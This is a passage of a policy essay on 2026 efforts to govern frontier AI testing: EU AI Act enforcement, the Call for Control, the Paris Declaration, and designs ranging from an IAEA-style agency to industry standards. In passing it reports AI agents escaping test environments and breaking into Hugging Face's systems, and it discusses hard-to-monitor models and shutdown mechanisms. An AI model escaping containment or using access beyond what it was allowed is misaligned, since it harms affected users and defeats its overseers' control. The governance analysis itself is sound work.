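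The Commission's requests went beyond the incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, says that the first round of questions covered security, including whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also mentioned external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports later questions about how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

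OpenAI had already filed a serious incident report that the Act may not have required, as Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. The report counts against the idea that developers always look for the narrowest reading of a rule, although a developer loses little by reporting an incident that is about to become public. Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and therefore used its formal powers.

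### Does the Act cover a model nobody has released?

*欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary by Zhang Ying on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), sets out the legal argument against the Commission, which starts with the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is somebody who places a model on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU. The duties to evaluate a model, protect it and report serious incidents all fall on providers. These duties might therefore not cover a model that escapes during an internal test.

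Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that "the AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, gave Euronews a different reading, saying the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources go further and say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

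Scannell's argument fits the wording of the exemption better. The Commission has a stronger case if the developer later sells the same model in Europe, because the Code expects developers who plan a release to begin assessing risk during development. So it matters which model escaped and whether Europeans can now buy it. Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to answer when journalists asked in September which versions were available in the EU.

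Virkkunen has publicly described the existing rules as adequate for rogue agents (*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, The News International, 2026). But even the official's reading leaves a large gap. Suppose Lantern's developer tests it in California with poor security. The Commission can investigate if Lantern escapes and disrupts a hospital in Lyon, but probably can't if it disrupts one in Ohio or stays contained by luck.

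American state laws already regulate more of the development process than EU law does. California has rules on internal use. Zhang notes that California also counts the computing used in retraining towards its threshold, and that Illinois lists development among the activities that trigger its law and requires yearly outside audits. If the courts side with Scannell, the difference will grow.

The Commission also depends heavily on what developers tell it. The independent experts on its Scientific Panel warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaign groups and researchers point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

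Enforcement could also bring trade retaliation. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a law other than the AI Act. A developer doesn't need to move to a laxer region if its home government can persuade the stricter one to hold back. Nobody has shown that this has happened with the AI Act, and the preparations for formal investigations suggest that it hasn't.

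### One safety framework for every market

The leading developers each wrote one safety policy for the whole company, rather than a strict one for Europe and a looser one for everywhere else. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. None of these policies set different capability thresholds for Europeans and Americans.

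A developer with one model has little reason to test it to two standards, which is a likelier explanation for this than the Brussels effect. All three policies came out before the EU Code and California's SB 53 existed, so the laws largely made an existing practice mandatory. Voluntary pledges probably helped too. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, and Meta and xAI published theirs the following year.

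These frameworks are therefore better evidence against a regional race to the bottom than for the idea that strict laws raise standards elsewhere. They don't prevent a race between companies, either. In its April 2025 version, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its standard in every region at once. SB 53 makes this harder to do quietly, because a developer has to publish and justify any important change to its framework.

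Developers are starting to publish separate documents for individual regions. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for California alongside its worldwide policy. Having two documents is harmless if both describe the same tests, and could even help, since the state can enforce the compliance framework. It would become a problem if the company promised more in its voluntary policy than in the framework and later treated only the framework as binding.

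OpenAI's support for matching state laws is also evidence against arbitrage, at least within the United States, because a company that hoped to exploit differences between state laws would want them to remain. Lehane urges states to pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard, and he includes independent audits among the essential elements. California's law doesn't require those audits, so OpenAI is backing stricter rules than its home state has.

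But a company can want rules that are both uniform and light. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have gone further than any of the three laws the company now praises. Lehane also warns against "policy creep" and says states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Those experts still can't make a developer submit to a test. If states followed this advice before Congress gave federal experts that power, every state would have the same rules, but no state would have the authority to run the hospital test on Lantern.

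## What states and companies say they want, and the designs on offer

OpenAI's support for matching state laws was one of many proposals for common rules that companies and governments made in 2026. Between September and November, 24 countries signed at least one of two international statements about testing frontier models. The statements help show which arrangements are politically possible. But signing required very little of these countries, and neither the United States nor China, whose developers make the strongest models, signed either one.

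### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched the Call on 21 September 2026. The official text, the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
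2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The Call's request for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, but only a government can make testing mandatory for every developer. UN members need only "explore" an institution. If they did create one and Lantern, the imagined frontier model, then completed the hospital attack in a test, the institution could call a meeting, but the Call doesn't mention any power to stop the release. The Call also leaves unclear whether "deployment" includes a developer's internal use.

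The launch announcement, the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), reported that 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The total seems to include Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries, possibly because another had joined. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

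Five of the ten members of NAAIMES, the network of government testing bodies, were therefore represented: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. Britain and the United States, the two members with the most experience of testing closed frontier models, were not represented. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

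### What Washington and Beijing have said

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump said the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He said his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres instead called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

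Trump's officials were already discussing some of those risks with China. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was open to talking about "shared risks" that weekend. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted the talks with Trump's public rejection of such limits. The speech is therefore strong evidence that the administration opposes a world authority over American developers, but much weaker evidence that it opposes cooperation on testing methods. CAISI, the American testing body, was still a member of NAAIMES in July.

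China's government says it wants a global institution, but on terms that Washington is unlikely to accept. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported talks within the UN about an international body to govern AI, and called for tests matched to a system's level of risk. It also opposed exclusive groups of countries and barriers in the AI supply chain, which would include American limits on chip exports. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes Chinese ambitions to build alternative institutions for governing AI. None of these proposals commits China to letting foreign evaluators test its models before release.

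The American and Chinese governments were far apart at earlier talks in Geneva in 2024, and the meeting achieved little. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

On 23 September the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports the speeches of the invited experts and executives rather than the positions of governments. The speakers agreed most clearly about incidents:

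- Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast, accurate reporting, and common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risk.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, a system for notifying governments of serious incidents, and ways for states to verify each other's commitments.
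- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had broken into in July, suggested making developers share the full record of what an agent did.

Amodei also proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would be easy to sign, but without verification countries could break it in secret. The existing treaty against biological weapons took effect in 1975 with no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining.

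### The Paris Declaration

President Macron hosted the signing of the second statement on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Élysée's version is titled *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), so reports use both names.

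Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies as signatories, which doesn't match the official list. She also reports that Google, Meta and China did not sign, nor did the United States, although Bessent took part.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would use shared technical standards, tools and methods that cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarking tools and stress-test results.

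A standard format would let North read South's report on Lantern without guessing which version South tested. The repository would be safer if it held methods and old tasks but not current tasks, which developers could train on.

The strength of the enforcement promise depends on each country's standards. The signatories commit to strict compliance with "safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. This means a good deal in a country with demanding standards, but until Parliament passes a law, it adds almost nothing in Britain, which has no statutory standards for frontier models. The words "or recognized" allow an authority to adopt a common international standard instead of writing its own, so the text is compatible with harmonisation, but it doesn't oblige anyone to accept a foreign decision.

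Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks. They also agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. A developer that already chooses its evaluators could probably sign this without changing anything.

The Declaration goes further on shutdowns. Developers promise mechanisms for stopping models within their control, including during training and internal use, which the EU's rules only partly cover. But being able to switch off Lantern helps only if someone has tested it well enough to know when they should.

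Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, says the text is weak. It contains no shared limits on risk and no deadlines for the framework or the repository, whereas the White House Accord gained deadlines in December.

### How much a signature proves

Signatures are poor evidence of what a government or company does. Britain did not sign the Call, yet its AISI runs some of the hardest tests in the world. Google did not sign in Paris but did sign the EU Code, which requires more of it. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, but three years later the Chinese and American governments still have no common test.

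A missing signature is hard to interpret too. France, Britain and Japan did not sign the Call in September but signed the Paris text seven weeks later. That text cites the Call as part of the groundwork for cooperation, so their absence probably didn't mean they opposed common standards. They may have disliked a particular phrase or had a different plan. According to Stanciuc, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

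The texts are more useful as evidence of what a willing group can agree on. The governments and companies that met in Paris mostly wanted a deal, but even they left out a common threshold and kept decisions with national authorities. A larger group that included the United States and China would be unlikely to agree on more soon. Laws, money for testing and access to unreleased models would be better evidence of what states and companies will accept, because they require giving something up.

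### Four ways to organise testing

The proposals fall into four broad designs, although some people support more than one.

| Design | Who measures | Who decides on release | How cheating comes to light | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style agency | National testers, with international inspectors checking them | National regulators in most versions | Chip records and inspections of data centres | Little, unless members also restrict chips |
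| Certified countries | National testers | National regulators | International audits of each country's regulator | They lose access to markets and chips |
| Common methods | National institutes | Each government | Repeat tests by other institutes | Nothing automatic; they can copy the methods |
| Industry standards | Developers and approved auditors | The developer | Audits and incident reports | Nothing, unless customers or governments object |

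None of these designs necessarily gives North a veto over Lantern's release in South. A certification system could come closest, if its minimum standards required each national regulator to delay a release when another country's institute found a serious danger.

### An agency on the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries haven't diverted nuclear material to weapons, and leaves the licensing of reactors to national regulators. A country declares the uranium and plutonium it holds, and IAEA inspectors compare the declaration with what they find, using seals, cameras and samples. If something is missing, the agency's board can report the country to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

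In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge makes a detailed case for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. National regulators would learn about large training runs in advance, and might eventually have to approve them. The international agency would grow out of the network of testing institutes. It would begin by monitoring whether countries followed agreed safeguards, and later try out inspections of data centres. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

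Belfield thinks the supply chain would make this easier than nuclear control. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. An agency could therefore track the chips. In one proposal, auditors send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A slow answer may mean the chip is being used for an undeclared training run. The auditors learn whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

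That would help find secret training, but somebody would still have to test Lantern to learn whether it could hack a hospital. Belfield also acknowledges that the proposals become much less attractive if developers find ways to train powerful models with less computing or across scattered sites. Chips are also much easier to count than copies of a model. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium, but a thief can carry Lantern's weights out of a building on a few drives.

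The IAEA's record is mixed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and they learned how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. Since 1997 countries have been able to sign a stronger agreement that gives inspectors access to more places. An AI agency that inspected only released models would likewise miss the models that companies use only internally.

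Finding a violation also doesn't end it. In 1992 the agency's samples showed that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted, but the country still tested a bomb in 2006.

Altman is the best-known supporter of this approach. In July he cited the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models for governing AI. He argued that rivals had governed dangerous technologies together before, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which calls enforcement the open question. The IAEA started work in 1957, at the height of the Cold War, but the treaty that made its inspections compulsory for most countries took effect only in 1970. Belfield expects AI institutions to take years or decades as well.

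Trump objects on grounds of sovereignty, because he doesn't want an international body to control an American industry. Others doubt that a treaty is the right tool. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the two governments should exchange technical best practices rather than negotiate something like an arms-control deal. They would limit the talks to shared problems such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. These exchanges could start quickly, but they would give neither side a way to check what the other was doing.

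### Certifying countries and restricting trade

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different kind of international body in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies or models. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for how a country regulates AI.
2. It checks whether each country's regulator meets them, and certifies those that do.
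3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
4. They can also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

The organisation could make these trade limits a condition of certification, so that a member couldn't quietly keep trading with everyone. Belfield supports a chips-only version, in which a country without a certified regime couldn't import the most advanced chips.

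This is the best of the four designs for preventing regulatory arbitrage, because countries that stay outside lose trade. In the earlier example, North's market was worth 30 to Lantern's developer, and South's grew to 200. The developer earned most, 210, by selling a compliant version in North and a laxer one in South. Suppose the developer is based in South, and North refuses imports until South has equally strict rules. The developer can no longer sell two versions. It can earn 202 if South adopts the rules or 200 if it doesn't, so it has a small reason to lobby for them. If South's market grew to 250, however, the developer would earn 247 with the rules and 250 without them, so it would lobby against them. South's government might still adopt them to keep its supply of chips.

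The proposal borrows from bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering. One of these, the Financial Action Task Force, reviews countries' money-laundering rules and publicly lists the countries with serious failings. Banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries as riskier. In 2022 it reported that 76% of assessed countries had satisfactorily adopted its 40 recommendations, up from 36% ten years earlier, but that many still didn't apply their laws effectively. An AI organisation could have the same problem if it certified a country for having a testing institute without checking whether the institute's tests allowed 5 million or 50 million tokens per attempt.

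A bigger difficulty is that this pressure works best on small countries, while the countries that matter most are the United States and China. Few governments would ban American software. Signatories of the two statements do have some influence over chips. The Netherlands signed both, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan, which signed in Paris, also supplies essential equipment and materials. But both countries work closely with Washington on export controls and would find it hard to use this influence against American developers.

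China would probably see the certified countries as the kind of exclusive group it has opposed since 2023. If it were certified itself, it might expect access to American chips in return for accepting inspections. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Washington should reject any such deal, and points out that the United States refused one in 2024.

Customs officers would also struggle to enforce an import ban, because they can't tell from inspecting a car whether an engineer used Lantern to design its brakes. If South's developer published Lantern's weights, people in North could download them without importing any goods.

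### Common methods and national decisions

Most of the governments that signed in Paris are already working towards shared methods, while each country still makes its own decisions. Drug regulators have cooperated in a similar way through ICH for decades. NAAIMES supplies part of the method for AI, and the Paris text gives it a role in making results easier to compare.

Macron made a good argument for this design in his speech to the General Assembly. According to Global Times, he called for every region to build its own computing power and models, and to be able to run its own checks on the AI it uses. He didn't want countries to rely on "a handful of private actors" for audits. His concern for sovereignty leads to more evaluators, unlike Trump's, which leads to fewer limits on developers. If the new institutes design some of their own tests, they could also catch dangers that AISI and CAISI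 miss.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, argues for narrow common tools instead of central regulation. It describes growing agreement on four risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and systems that escape human control. It recommends testing models for these risks before release and reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours. Models would face extra scrutiny if their training compute passed a threshold somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations and there was evidence of unusually strong capabilities.

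There is less agreement than the article suggests. Of the rules that would apply to Lantern in the EU, California, Britain and China, only the EU rules call for tests of harmful manipulation. Chinese law requires content tests before launch, but the Chinese testing the article cites comes from a laboratory's framework and technical standards. The computing band would also cover very few models, so the capability test would have to decide most cases, and governments haven't agreed on one.

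OpenAI also supports a version of this design. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a network of national institutions that share methods and recognise each other's evidence. The company helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, to turn broad international standards into criteria that an assessor can check. OpenAI also wants evaluators to disclose much the same details as Christoph's standard summary would include, along with the resources they allowed and how they validated the results. A second institute could then see at once whether a test had used too few tokens.

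The institutes still need access to models and somebody willing to act on their findings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But they warn that its access depends on developers' goodwill and has been under threat. Such an institute may hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses a developer, since the developer can refuse access next time. A law that guaranteed access would remove this problem, at least for the developers it covers, but agreeing on methods with nine other institutes would not.

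### Standards set by industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarises a report by The Information that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. The body would set standards for pre-release tests and incident reports, and certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but the plan no longer includes it because a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

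The AI companies' proposed body is based on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. The law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine members or expel them from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. The AI companies have not said how their body would punish a member. It would also lack the legal backing that FINRA depends on, so nothing would stop a developer from leaving.

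FINRA also shows why a standards body's scope matters. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member while he ran one of the largest frauds in history, but FINRA said it had no authority over the firm's investment advice business, where the fraud took place. A body that set standards only for tests before release could overlook internal deployment in the same way.

The evidence on self-regulation in other industries is mixed. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded a private institute that inspects their plants, and scholars often credit it with improving safety. The operators also answered to a strict federal regulator, and each knew that another company's accident could ruin its own business. Chemical companies tried a similar programme called Responsible Care. In 2000 the business scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members were improving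 their environmental performance more slowly than other firms. The programme had no outside checks or explicit penalties at the time, so companies could join for the reputation and change little.

Speed is the best argument for the industry plan. Developers understand their models better than anyone else, and they could put a shared standard into use before Congress passes a law. Lehane (2026) makes this argument for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wants developers to start on common standards now, with or without government support, and says these should complement mandatory federal rules. He would begin with monitoring for misalignment, which means a model pursuing its task in ways that violate human intentions or limits.

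Lehane also objects that frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules, which is one of the best reasons to be wary of self-regulation. He wants democratically accountable standards and independent verification instead. The Standards Authority, as reported, would replace several private sets of rules with one. Stan notes that Bill Gates has called self-regulation insufficient for AI and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it.

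OpenAI has backed quite different arrangements over the year:

- **May:** Lehane said the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* adds that it could link CAISI with other countries' institutes.
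- **June:** The company published a plan for federal law and a stronger CAISI, which it announced in OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026).
- **July:** Altman proposed international governance on the model of nuclear power, aviation and finance.
- **September:** OpenAI proposed international standards shortly after the American and Chinese talks, as Curi (2026), in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*, reports. It asked Washington to lead the work, which would include standards for AI that improves itself, according to *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026).

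These proposals can fit together. Industry would write the evaluation methods, CAISI would test models, and an international body would link the institutes. They also leave OpenAI free to support whichever part advances first. A government could gauge the company's commitment by asking it to accept a specific burden, such as guaranteeing that foreign institutes can test each new model before OpenAI starts using it internally.

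Britain has chosen to work alongside industry. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 12 October 2026, sets out a plan to help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It also says that AI's progress has outpaced several ways of managing its risks, and that some risks now appear during development, before release. Developers may be more open with an adviser than with an inspector, and AISI's experience should make the resulting methods better than those companies would write alone. But an adviser that depends on developers for access may find it hard to insist on an expensive test.

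Companies that didn't join the Standards Authority could ignore its rules, and the report names neither Meta nor any Chinese developer among the Authority's founders. Lehane also wants standards on when development should slow or stop. Agreeing to these would be the most important promise on the list, but even willing companies would probably need a government's permission, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.
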